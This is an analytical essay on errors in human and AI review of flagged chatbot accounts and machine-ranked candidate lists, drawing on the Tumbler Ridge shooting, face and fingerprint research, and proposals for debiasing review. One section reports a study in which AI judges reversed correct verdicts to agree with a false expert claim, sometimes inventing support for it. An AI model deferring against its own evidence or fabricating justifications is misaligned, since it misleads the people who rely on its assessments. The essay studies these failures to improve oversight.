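In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described scenes of gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Some urged the company to call, but its leaders decided against it, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*, which draws on the same report. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself.

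Two weeks later OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, confirming that staff had reviewed the account and considered whether to refer it (O'Leary, 2026). They had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's threshold required. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after Van Rootselaar's name became public.

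Unlike White's passport staff, who failed to recognise a face, OpenAI's staff noticed the violation and banned the account. The miss occurred because the evidence met the criterion for a ban but not the higher one for a referral. More skilled reviewers would have helped only if something in the text distinguished Van Rootselaar from people who write violent scenes and never hurt anyone. Otherwise, the company could have caught her only by lowering the referral criterion and referring many of those people as well.

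How low the criterion should be depends on the harm of each error. Let *p* be the probability that a user is planning an attack, *M* the harm the attack would do, *q* the chance that a referral would prevent it, and *V* the harm of sending police to an innocent person. On average a referral does more good than harm if

*p* × *q* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *V*.

If an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless police visit and a referral would prevent one attack in ten, the company should refer any user whose odds of planning an attack are better than 1 to 1,000. If it waited until an attack was as likely as not, it would be treating a one-in-ten chance of preventing an attack as worth no more than sparing one person a needless visit. OpenAI hasn't expressed its threshold as a probability, so we can't say how strict it was in these terms. But evidence of imminent planning is hard to find in a chat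 log, and a company that requires it will fail to refer some users whom many people would want the police to know about.

The formula doesn't handle some opposing arguments well. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI said that it avoids referring too many users because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*, human rights lawyer Cynthia Khoo warned against making AI companies "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". The harm from such surveillance falls on every chatbot user, including those no reviewer ever considers, so it doesn't fit into *V*.

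The value of *q* also falls as referrals increase, because the police have less time for each. YouTube's head of UK public policy made this argument to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry that followed the murder of three girls in 2024, saying that it would be impractical to report every removed item of hate speech, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. Hate speech is a much broader category than planned violence, so his argument supports choosing carefully whom to refer more than it supports referring almost nobody.

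In Van Rootselaar's case, *q* is very hard to estimate. The police already knew about her mental health problems and had removed guns from her home, though the guns were later returned. They didn't know about her conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI's reviewers probably didn't know about the guns. Either group might have judged her differently with the other's information.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account if it found it today. The company had revised its protocol some months earlier, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time for the account to be referred. But whoever decided that this account would now qualify knew what its owner had done. Witnesses who learn that they picked the suspect remember having a better view than they did, and people who know about a massacre may likewise find the warning signs clearer than they were. In December 2026 a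 California judge refused to keep the chat logs sealed, apart from narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026), so the public will also read them knowing about the massacre.

It would be more informative to know how many other users the revised protocol would have referred to the police. Osman (2026) reported in The Logic that Canada's minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the previous year. Counting the accounts that crossed the new threshold, and those whose owners had since harmed someone, would show how many false alarms the change produces.

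### How the task differs from a face search

| | Face search | Misuse review |
|---|---|---|
| True cases on the list | One at most | Any number, including none |
| Question | Is this the same person? | Did this user break a rule, and are they dangerous? |
| Evidence | Two images | A conversation, and sometimes earlier ones |
| How an error comes to light | An alibi, DNA or other evidence | An appeal or an attack, if at all |

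Relative judgement should cause fewer errors in a misuse queue than in a police lineup, because the queue can contain any number of true cases. In Wells's removal experiment, witnesses chose the next-best face when the culprit's was missing. A reviewer who has cleared nine conversations has no similar reason to judge the tenth to be misuse.

Reviewers can still end up comparing flags with one another if something limits how many cases go forward. A team with time to investigate five cases a day will tend to escalate the five worst, even on a day when none deserves it or when 20 do. A reviewer who can mark a flag as low priority, as OpenAI's reviewers can, is also partly comparing it with the other flags.

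Reviewers may also compare each conversation with what they have read recently, which can change the standard they apply. What counts as a threat might depend on the other messages a reviewer has seen that week, unlike whether two photographs show the same man. Cox's paper on rare targets contrasts their effect with prevalence-induced concept change, in which people expand a category to include milder cases as clear ones become rare. A reviewer who rarely sees an explicit threat might begin to treat dark jokes as threats.

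That would work against the usual effect of rarity, which is to make people miss more. Attackers are so rare among chatbot users that both effects could be strong. O'Leary puts ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions. If there are 500 million, the third-quarter referrals amount to one for every 2.5 million users, and most of the people referred may never have attacked anyone. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* says the inquiry examined a list of just over 30 mass-casualty cases involving AI tools, across 11 models. A reviewer could easily spend years in the job without reading a future attacker's conversation.

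Ordinary violations are presumably much more common in the queue, but that may not help reviewers catch the rare ones. Players of the airport search game found most of the common illegal items and missed most of the very rare ones. Reviewers who deal with fraud and harassment all day might likewise miss a planned shooting. Since a stretched category produces false alarms and rarity produces misses, we can't tell from experiments on faces which error such reviewers would make more often.

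A flag's rank probably affects the reviewer's verdict less than it does in a face search, because judging the top conversation to be misuse doesn't rule out the others. It has a greater effect on whether anyone reviews the flag at all. If reviewers have time for only 200 of 5,000 flags, the ranking in effect clears the other 4,800, and any misuse missed among them won't appear in measures of the reviewers' accuracy.

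### Rules that leave room for argument

Two reviewers who disagree about whether a violent story breaks a rule may both have a reasonable reading of the rule, whereas if two examiners disagree about whether fingerprints match, one of them is wrong. An error rate for misuse reviewers therefore has to compare them with somebody else's judgement, such as that of a panel of senior staff, and it will count honest disagreements as errors.

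Vague rules probably make reviewers more susceptible to a machine's verdict. Reviewers know that software has marked every conversation in their queue as suspicious, and this acts like a weaker version of the labels in the face-matching experiments. By the formula given earlier, if the labels are right 75% of the time, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.56 should move the criterion by about 0.9 between a "guilty" and an "innocent" label. A reviewer with a d′ of 1, who can barely apply the rule, should move it by 2.2. It is more reasonable for the second reviewer to rely on the machine, but that reviewer's judgment also adds less to what the machine had already found.

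Predicting violence is even harder than matching faces. A face-matching question already has a right answer when the reviewer looks, even if a bad photograph hides it. But a user who writes about a shooting may not have decided whether to carry one out, in which case even a perfect reading can't produce the right answer. OpenAI's threshold avoids some of this difficulty by asking reviewers to look for signs of planning instead of making a forecast, though the Tumbler Ridge case showed the drawback of that choice.

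Background information can be proper evidence when a reviewer is judging intent. Stewart and Kukucka's participants only had to match faces, so a criminal record shouldn't have swayed them. But a user's earlier conversations can help show why the user is asking about explosives, and a reviewer who ignored those conversations would often do worse. However, if earlier flags already raised the classifier's score, a reviewer who relies on both the score and the flags counts the same evidence twice. This error is worse if nobody ever confirmed the flags.

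### What the full text can settle

A misuse queue, like a face search, turns up innocent people who resemble guilty ones. But a conversation usually contains more than the features that got it flagged. A novelist and a poisoner may ask the same question, and the rest of the conversation may show which of them is writing. Access to the full text should therefore help reviewers tell such users apart when the question is what a user was doing. It helps less when the whole conversation could have come from either kind of user, as may happen with a person who has violent fantasies and one who has violent plans.

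This advantage disappears if the text is shortened before it reaches the person who decides. Rijo relays press reports about a Brazilian farmer who was accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet and banned from approaching his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

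If the lawyer is right, the investigators couldn't tell whether the man had raised the most alarming ideas himself or was responding to the chatbot's suggestions. "Yes, tomorrow" is alarming as an answer to a question about a murder, but not to one about a dentist appointment. The chatbot's missing messages might also have made him look worse, for example by showing that he kept going after it urged him to stop. OpenAI's own reviewers look at the surrounding conversation, so missing context may be a problem mainly after a case leaves the company.

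The Brazilian case also involved at least three organisations before the arrest, and each could have treated the previous step as confirmation. OpenAI's reviewers started from a machine's flag, the FBI from OpenAI's decision to refer the case, and the Brazilian authorities from the FBI's decision to pass it on. Unless someone found new evidence, such as a weapon or a witness, all of these decisions rested on the same messages. Counting them as separate reasons to believe the accusation would repeat the mistake described in the previous section, where the evidence was a face rather than messages.

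### Errors that nobody reports back

Investigators who arrest the wrong person after a fingerprint or face search sometimes discover the mistake, as the FBI did with Brandon Mayfield. Misuse reviewers will discover theirs less often, because a guilty user whom they clear has no reason to complain, a banned user can open another account, and the police may never tell the company what came of a referral. The absence of known-innocent items on the list therefore matters more in misuse review, since fewer errors come to light by other means. That absence also gives reviewers little chance to learn from practice. Passport officers, who also got almost no feedback, were no more accurate after years in the job.

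The feedback that reviewers do get is lopsided. After a user whom reviewers had passed over killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, ministers summoned OpenAI and victims sued it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. A needless police visit to an innocent user draws no comparable response. Reviewers and their managers will probably respond by lowering the criterion for referral, even if the old one was sensible. More than 200 referrals in a quarter could reflect such a shift, better detection or more users, but nobody outside the company can tell which without a figure for earlier quarters.

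Because reviewers learn so little about outcomes, they may become more confident when others agree with them, as Luus and Wells's witnesses did. Misuse reviewers seem at least as susceptible to this as witnesses, because they often have nothing else to check their judgement against. The dozen OpenAI employees who debated Van Rootselaar's account heard one another's opinions, so a consensus among them would have been weaker evidence than 12 separate judgements. Their disagreement is more informative, because it shows that people who knew the rules, and had presumably read similar material before, couldn't agree on whether this account met the threshold.

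### Machine hints in video moderation

The best direct evidence on how professional reviewers use machine suggestions comes from video review. In *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022), Deodhar, Ma and colleagues worked with Google reviewers who check videos against hundreds of detailed rules and have too little time to watch everything. The researchers trained models to find segments that might break a rule and tested two ways of showing reviewers the results.

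In the first design, reviewers saw the models' scores as a line graph along the video's timeline and could jump to the peaks. In the second, the software ranked suspicious segments by their highest score and by the seriousness of the suspected violation, then marked only the top few on the timeline. Reviewers accepted or rejected each one. The researchers set the cut-off to catch as many violations as possible while keeping at least 40% of the marked segments correct.

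Reviewers accepted 35% of these hints. Of the violating segments they submitted, 56% didn't overlap with any hint, so they found more than half by themselves. Deodhar and colleagues see little sign of automation bias in these figures. The 56% supports their view because it shows that reviewers kept looking beyond the hints. The 35% is weaker evidence because it doesn't show which hints they accepted. If 40 hints in 100 are correct and a reviewer accepts 35 at random, about 14 of those will be correct and 21 wrong, but the acceptance rate will be the same as if all 35 were correct.

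A better test is whether the final decisions improved. One expert and two ordinary reviewers judged each video independently, and the researchers treated the expert's decision as correct. Precision in the table below is the share of videos marked as violating that really were, and recall is the share of violating videos that reviewers caught. The figures are relative changes, so a 10% rise could mean going from 50% to 55%.

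| Sample and change | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, graphs added | +9.8% | +1.4% |
| Ordinary traffic, marked segments added to graphs | +10.0% | +5.6% |
| Videos with hints, graphs added | +4.2% | +3.6% |
| Videos with hints, marked segments added to graphs | +7.0% | +14.3% |

On ordinary traffic, precision rose so much more than recall that, if the mix of videos stayed the same, reviewers must have caught more violations and raised fewer false alarms. A change of criterion can't do both, so the hints seem to have improved the reviewers' discriminability. In face matching, similarity scores and labels did that only when the machine was much better than the people using it.

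Some of the improvement may not be real. Deodhar and colleagues say the experts looked beyond the hints, which suggests the experts saw them too. If the same wrong hint misled an expert and an ordinary reviewer, the study would count the reviewer's mistake as a correct decision. The researchers also give no margins of error, and the last row of the table comes from only 682 videos.

Still, there are good reasons why hints might work better than verdicts. A hint shows a busy reviewer where to look in a long video, which is hard to work out alone. The evidence stays in view, so a wrong hint wastes only a few seconds. A misuse reviewer is in a similar position if they see a whole conversation with the suspicious passages marked, but not if they see only those passages, because they can't look for evidence in the rest of the conversation.

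The reviewers in the video study also rejected about two hints in three, so they were constantly reminded that the machine could be wrong. Fysh and Bindemann's students were misled most after a long run of correct labels. The video study therefore can't show how reviewers would treat a system that was right 95% of the time, and they might check its hints less carefully.

Accepting a wrong hint can also affect later models, because Deodhar and colleagues used the reviewers' answers to train the next version. A model trained on the wrong answer will make the same suggestion again, perhaps with a higher score. The researchers tested the models on labels that reviewers had produced without marked segments, which kept accepted hints from distorting the measurements but would not stop the models from learning the errors.

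### When an AI model reviews first

OpenAI includes reasoning models among its detection tools, so an AI model may have assessed a flag before a person sees it. An AI model doesn't get tired or fear for its job, and it can read a conversation of any ordinary length in full. But an earlier verdict can sway it, and more easily than one might expect.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested AI models that judged whether other AI systems had completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to check the result. Each judge assessed every task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process, changing only one sentence in what the judges were given, by adding a claim that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

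The experiments used four judges and five sets of tasks, all with answers that a program could verify. A false claim from a supposed expert led every judge to reverse some correct verdicts on every set, up to 40% for the worst combination of judge and set. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved successfully, then failed the work because the supposed expert had failed it. Even when the person commenting admitted to having "only skimmed" the work, the judges reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

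These judges had evidence that should have settled the matter. Giving an expert's opinion some weight is sensible, and a judge with no evidence of its own should follow it. But in about 70% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then overrode it to agree with the expert. The smaller models more often invented support for the expert's view or stopped investigating at the first sign that seemed to confirm it.

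The more steps the Claude models took to investigate, the more often the false claim changed their verdict, although the correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.23). Hard tasks probably take more steps and also leave more room for doubt, which could produce this pattern even if investigation itself does no harm. The two other models showed the opposite tendency.

In a separate test with one of the Claude models, stating that a fault was present influenced the model much more than asking it to check for one, and "definitely" had more influence than "might". Claims from an expert were the most persuasive and claims from another AI judge were the least, but claims from every source had a substantial effect. A note that named a source but made no claim had no more effect than meaningless text of the same length. The pattern in people is similar, since "same person" changed their answers more reliably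 than a similarity score did.

False claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success on four of the five sets of tasks. This would matter in misuse review because a flag is a claim that something is wrong. If a simple classifier passes a conversation to an AI reviewer labeled "violates the violence policy", these results suggest the reviewer will condemn some users it would otherwise have cleared. Brown and colleagues didn't test misuse review, where the effect could be smaller or larger. They suspect that judges are easier to sway when the answer is harder to verify, and whether a user means harm is much harder to verify than whether 200 rows arrived.

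The order of options can affect AI reviewers as well as people. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, asked six models to rate texts by choosing from five descriptions of quality, and changed the order of the descriptions. Without any bias, each position would receive 20% of the choices. When the models rated summaries of news articles, one chose the first position 28% of the time, another chose the last 31% of the time, and a third was almost unaffected. If a company asks a model to choose between "harmless", "borderline" and "dangerous", the order of those words could change some verdicts, and replacing the model could reverse the direction of the error.

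When an AI model reviews a flag before a human does, these errors can reach the human with persuasive reasons attached. A score of 0.9 gives no reasons, but an AI reviewer can write a fluent page of them, and some may be made up in support of the original flag. The written assessment can also reveal the error. When a Claude model in Brown and colleagues' experiment deferred to the false expert, it had usually written down the correct finding first, so a human could notice the contradiction by reading the whole assessment but not by reading only the final verdict.

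## Which changes to the review process reduce the errors, and at what cost?

Stewart and Kukucka propose several safeguards for people who review face searches. Reviewers would be told that the culprit may not be among the candidates, see the candidates one at a time in random order, and decide without knowing the scores. A second person would then check the result without knowing the first reviewer's decision. Stewart and Kukucka did not test any of these safeguards, and few of them have been tested on machine-generated lists.

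Some of these safeguards may only make reviewers stricter, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. Most of them also take reviewers' time.

### Telling reviewers that there may be nothing to find

Warning witnesses that the culprit might be absent corrects the belief that someone in the lineup must be the culprit. In Malpass and Devine's lineup experiment, this warning sharply reduced mistaken choices, and most witnesses still identified the culprit when he was present.

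Letting reviewers reject everyone on a machine-made list clearly isn't enough to prevent errors. Participants in the studies by White and by Stewart and Kukucka had that option, but they often chose somebody when the right person wasn't on the list.

It may help more to tell reviewers how often past flags were true. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 judges 1,000 flags, of which 100 are true, but believes that half are. By the formula given earlier for the best criterion, this reviewer will catch 77 true cases and condemn 204 innocent users. If the reviewer learns the real share and adjusts fully, the number of innocent users condemned will fall to 12, but the number of true cases caught will fall to 24. A company that considers a miss worse than a false alarm should therefore tell reviewers so when it gives them the real share. Giving reviewers this information costs almost nothing, but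 nobody seems to have measured how it affects reviewers of machine-made lists.

### One at a time, but to the end of the list

Viewing items one at a time should discourage reviewers from choosing whichever fits best. This has little downside in a misuse queue, because each account needs its own verdict. On a face or fingerprint list, reviewers can lose useful information, because comparing candidates can show which features are common. The lineup experiments described earlier give little reason to expect that reviewers will discriminate better between correct and incorrect flags when they view items one at a time.

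In this model, reviewers also make fewer errors on target-present lists if they look at every candidate before choosing. With a list of 20, a criterion of 2, and mean evidence of 3 for the right item, as in the earlier examples, a reviewer who picks the best candidate above the criterion after seeing them all will find the right item on 80% of these lists. A reviewer who stops at the first candidate above the criterion will find it on 68%, if it is equally likely to be anywhere on the list. On target-absent lists, both reviewers will wrongly choose a candidate 37% of the time, so viewing candidates in sequence reduces false alarms only if it raises the reviewer's criterion.

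### Cutting the list

In the FBI data described earlier, the identified print was among the top three candidates more than 90% of the time. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 searches, 100 of which return a list of 20 that includes the right print, and an examiner has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each innocent candidate. The examiner will accept at least one innocent candidate on about 164 of the 900 lists that lack the right print. Shortening the lists to three candidates reduces that to about 27, but the examiner will never see up to ten of the 100 right prints.

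The FBI's figure may make short lists look safer than they are. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, warn that if 95% of hits are in first place, examiners may pay less attention to lower candidates or skip them. Identifications would then cluster in first place partly because examiners had not checked the lower candidates carefully.

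One advantage of a score threshold is that it can produce an empty list. Heyer and colleagues' experiment supports shorter lists for faces, but they varied the list length rather than the threshold. In a misuse queue, raising the threshold clears accounts that nobody has read, so the company would need to review a random sample of accounts below the threshold to learn what misuse it is missing.

### Shuffling the order and hiding the scores

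Gibb and Riemen describe the Dutch national police's fingerprint system, which Riemen manages. Its candidate lists show the stored print, a file number and a score, but not the person's name. The police are considering whether to also remove the score and shuffle the list, and Gibb and Riemen say more research is needed on how this would affect examiners.

Caution about shuffling the list is sensible. In one of Dror and Wertheim's experiments, shuffling increased misses enough to raise a miss rate of 27% to about 36%, and also increased false identifications on lists of ten. In another experiment, it had no significant effect on misses.

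However, the examiners in these experiments didn't know that the order had been shuffled, so those who trusted it were following a meaningless ranking. If a laboratory told its examiners that the order was random, they would have no reason to favour the top candidate and might look more evenly at the rest. Dror and Wertheim's results show that examiners use the ranking, but not how they would perform if they knew the order was random.

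A misuse team shouldn't shuffle its whole queue. If reviewers have time for 200 of the 5,090 flags in the earlier example, a random 200 will contain only about three or four of the 90 true cases. The team can use the ranking to decide which accounts to review and then shuffle those, so that the reviewer doesn't know which ones ranked highest.

### A verdict before the score

An examiner who has already seen a suspect's clear print may start to find its features in a smudged print from a crime scene. Linear sequential unmasking prevents this by making the examiner analyse the crime scene print first. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI adopted a more linear approach partly because investigators found this kind of circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

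Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the method to expert decisions in general, arguing that people can reach different conclusions from the same information when they see it in a different order. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that under LSU-E, experts receive only relevant information and start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For a flagged account, the reviewer would read the conversation first and see the score last. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) presents a tool for applying LSU-E in casework.

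The Dutch system requires examiners to analyse the crime scene print and lock that analysis before they see the candidate's print. During the analysis, they mark features in green, yellow or red, depending on how clear they are. They use blue for any feature they notice only after seeing the candidate's print, so a later reader can see how much of the match depends on those features.

Experiments in other fields suggest that changing the order may not be enough. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, most with no experience in risk assessment, to assess the risk that a fictional sex offender would reoffend. Participants filled in a standard risk scale, learned that it rated his risk below average, and said whether their own assessment would be higher, lower or the same. Some also read details that the scale doesn't use, such as his lack of empathy for the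 victim.

| When participants read the extra details | Departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before using the scale | 76% |
| After using the scale | 72% |

Nearly all the departures were upward. Withholding the details made a large difference, but delaying them made almost none. The evidence against a benefit from delay was moderate, and weak when the researchers excluded participants who had filled in the scale incorrectly.

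This didn't fully test recording a verdict first, because participants gave their assessment only once, after they had finished reading. Critics also objected that Dror and Kukucka's method would exclude irrelevant details altogether. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere reply that psychologists who assess offenders often have no clear rule about what is relevant, but agree that future studies should test experts and the other parts of the method.

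*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* reports a study of deaths from a single gunshot wound. Participants first reached a conclusion from the autopsy, then changed it to fit what they learned about the circumstances. Changing it may have been reasonable, since an autopsy often can't show who fired the gun. The order of the information made little difference, and the paper suggests that order also matters little when the autopsy settles the question.

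Recording a verdict before seeing the score preserves a judgement that this score hasn't influenced, and shows how often the reviewer changes that verdict after seeing it. It can't stop the reviewer from following the score later. Participants in Mueller and colleagues' study worked this way and became more accurate, but the machine they used made no errors. This method takes extra time because reviewers must answer twice.

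### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first verdict

Gibb and Riemen point out that an examiner can influence a colleague just by calling a case easy when handing it over. The colleague may also hesitate to contradict somebody senior. In the Dutch system, two examiners therefore analyse a possible match without seeing each other's work. If they disagree, three more examine it and then discuss it, and if those three can't agree, the most cautious conclusion stands. A difficult print can take up eight examiners' time, and the police often decide that the last stage isn't worth it.

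Even these examiners aren't completely blind, because they receive a print only after a colleague has found a candidate that seems to match. Gibb and Riemen also give no error rates from before and after the police adopted the procedure, so their account shows that it is workable but not that it prevents errors.

Better evidence comes from face matching. O'Toole summarises an experiment in which pairs of people were more accurate than individuals, whether they discussed the faces or the researchers averaged their separate ratings. Discussion was no more accurate than averaging. In simulations, accuracy was close to perfect with groups of eight.

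Signal detection theory shows why adding a second reviewer can work better than making the first one stricter. If the reviewer from the first section became strict enough to condemn 1% of innocent users instead of 10%, they would catch only 59% of guilty users instead of 90%. If two such reviewers both had to find a user guilty before the company condemned them, and the reviewers' errors were independent, the company would also condemn 1% of innocent users but catch 81% of guilty ones. Averaging the two reviewers' ratings would catch 90% while still condemning 1% of innocent users.

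Real reviewers' errors overlap, because some innocent conversations would fool almost anybody. If *r* is the correlation between the errors in two equally good reviewers' ratings, the average has a discriminability of

d′ × √[2 / (1 + *r*)].

With an *r* of 0.5, averaging catches 74% of guilty users at a 1% false-alarm rate. That is still well above 59%, but much of the benefit is lost.

A second review doesn't have to double the work. In the queue of 5,090 flags, the first reviewer condemned 81 guilty and 500 innocent users. If a second reviewer checks only those 581 accounts, this adds about 11% to the work, and if the two reviewers' errors are independent, the company will condemn 73 guilty and 50 innocent users. But a reviewer who receives only condemned accounts can guess the first verdict. Mixing in the same number of cleared accounts would hide that verdict and raise the extra work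 to about 23%.

### Known true cases in the queue

To measure misses, a company needs to slip in accounts it already knows are guilty, because fillers can't be used for this. The share of these known-guilty accounts that reviewers clear is an estimate of their miss rate.

Searching for misses directly takes much longer. In the same queue, the reviewer cleared 4,509 accounts, of which nine were guilty, so rereading 500 of them would turn up about one miss. The company can instead insert known true cases and count how many the reviewer clears. If the reviewer clears 15 of 100, the estimated miss rate is 15%, with a plausible range of about 9% to 23%.

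Forensic laboratories use a similar method called blind proficiency testing, in which examiners don't know that a case is a test. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* (Gardner and Neuman, 2023) reports that authorities have recommended it several times and that laboratories have been slow to adopt it, though some use it in almost all their disciplines. Dror and Wertheim's experiments show that blind testing is also possible with machine-made lists.

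Adding known true cases to the queue makes true cases more common, which should itself reduce misses. Suppose 10 of 1,000 flags are true, and a reviewer with a d′ of 2.56 tries to make as few errors as possible. By the earlier formula, this reviewer will catch three of the 10 and condemn one innocent user. Adding 100 known true cases raises the share of true cases to 10%. The reviewer will then catch six or seven of the 10 real cases, but condemn about 16 innocent users. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The miss rate measured in the altered queue will also be lower than the miss rate in an ordinary one.

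It will also be too low if the known cases are easy, and they may be, because most are known only because an earlier reviewer caught them. I know of no experiment on how inserted cases affect errors in a misuse queue. The company must also make sure nobody bans or reports a real user a second time because of a test.

### Choosing better reviewers

Passport officers' scores varied so widely in White's test that choosing officers who score well could reduce errors more than changing what their screens show. Training looks less promising, since Stewart and Kukucka describe its benefits for face matching as small and inconsistent.

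Tests that predict performance in the job are hard to find. O'Toole reports that a standard face-matching test predicted how well people matched other faces, but not how well they recognised someone by body or movement. So-called super-recognisers were also inconsistent from one face task to another. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found that scores on a demanding test of face memory didn't predict accuracy in its experiment, and warns against selecting people by a single test.

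A misuse team would therefore have to test applicants on conversations like those in its queue, for which experienced reviewers had agreed on the verdicts. Even then, it should expect only part of the apparent gain. If test scores correlate at 0.5 with job performance, the top quarter of applicants will average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean on the test but only about 0.6 on the job. Selecting better reviewers also does nothing about bias, since an able reviewer can still follow a wrong score.

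### Does hiding a good score waste evidence?

The main objection to hiding scores is that an accurate score is useful evidence. If the machine distinguishes guilty users from innocent ones better than the reviewer does, a reviewer who never sees its score will make avoidable errors.

This is a good argument against leaving the score out of the decision, but the reviewer doesn't have to be the one who takes it into account. The company can collect an independent human rating and combine it with the score by formula. An earlier section showed that evidence of strength *x* multiplies the odds of guilt by e^(d′*x*). With independent evidence from a human (*h*) and a machine (*m*), the multipliers combine:

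odds after = odds before × e^(d′ₕ*x*ₕ + d′ₘ*x*ₘ).

Suppose the odds that an account is guilty start at 1 to 99. The machine has a d′ of 3 and gives the account a score 1.5 standard deviations above the midpoint between guilty and innocent, which multiplies the odds by 90 and raises the probability of guilt to 48%. The reviewer has a d′ of 2 and puts the account half a standard deviation below the midpoint, which multiplies the odds by 0.37 and lowers the probability to 25%. The machine's score counts for more because the machine is more accurate, but the reviewer's doubts still nearly halve the probability.

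The next table gives the share of correct verdicts when half of the items are true and the two judgements are combined in the best way.

| Who judges | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 84% | 84% |
| Machine alone | 93% | 93% |
| Two reviewers | 92% | 88% |
| Reviewer and machine | 96% | 94% |

In a 2018 experiment that O'Toole summarises, Phillips and colleagues compared forensic face examiners with four algorithms, the newest of which did better than the median examiner. Combining one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was again more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. Averaging several examiners' ratings also raised the weaker examiners' scores.

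People seem to be bad at combining their own judgment with a machine's in their heads. Carragher and Hancock's participants, for example, overruled an accurate machine. The formula avoids that problem, but it gains little when the reviewer and the machine tend to make the same errors, as the last column of the table shows. Reviewers who have already seen the score are more likely to repeat the machine's errors, so the score is more useful if it is hidden until they have made their own judgment.

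Phillips and colleagues used pairs of faces whose identities they knew. A misuse team usually doesn't know which of its past verdicts were right, so it can't easily work out how much weight to give the reviewer and the machine. It would have to estimate the weights from confirmed cases among the flagged accounts, and repeat this whenever the classifier changed. The formula also can't account for decisive evidence a reviewer finds, such as a message showing that the user was quoting a film, so reviewers need a way to override it with a written reason.

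### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in policing, border control and recruitment. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

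A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from a security camera. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply to some searches where a mistake can lead to an arrest.

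These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include face searches. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't clearly cover a chatbot company checking whether its own users have broken its rules, so Article 14 probably doesn't apply to most misuse queues. The list can cover a system that helps the police assess whether someone is likely to commit a crime.

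Making reviewers aware of automation bias probably won't reduce errors much by itself, since labels swayed the students in Fysh and Bindemann's study even after a warning that some were wrong. The two-person rule is more promising, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly bar the second person from knowing the first one's verdict. If the second person knows it, the confirmation may add very little.

### A procedure for 20 flagged accounts

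Suppose a company has enough staff to review 20 flagged accounts closely, and about one in five of its past flags proved correct. It could proceed as follows.

1. A colleague who won't judge the accounts takes the 20 with the highest scores and adds two known true cases and two known harmless ones. The colleague hides the scores and shuffles all 24. This keeps rank and score from influencing the first verdict, and the known cases will reveal some misses and false alarms. The evidence for hiding scores and rank comes from faces and fingerprints, and is mixed.

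2. The reviewer reads a short note saying that about one in five such flags has proved true and that any number in this batch may be, including none. The note is meant to prevent false alarms by reviewers who expect to find something. Its likely effect is an extrapolation from police lineups.

3. The reviewer opens one account and sees the whole conversation, with the suspicious passages marked. The marks help prevent misses in long conversations, and the full text guards against false alarms from one-sided excerpts. Deodhar and colleagues' study of video reviewers supports the marks, and is the closest evidence for any of these steps.

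4. Before opening the next account, the reviewer writes down the rule at issue, the passage that best supports a violation and the most plausible innocent explanation. The reviewer then gives one rating for whether the user broke the rule and another for whether the user is dangerous, since a ban and a call to the police need different criteria. The system locks both ratings. Judging against a written rule should discourage relative judgement and keep the standard from drifting, but nobody has tested this in a misuse queue.

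5. After the last account, the system reveals the scores and any earlier violations that somebody confirmed. The reviewer may change a rating but must give a reason, and the system keeps both versions. This exposes automation bias without throwing the score away. Mueller and colleagues' experiment with faces offers some support, while the studies of risk assessment and gunshot deaths suggest that reviewers may still defer to what they learn last.

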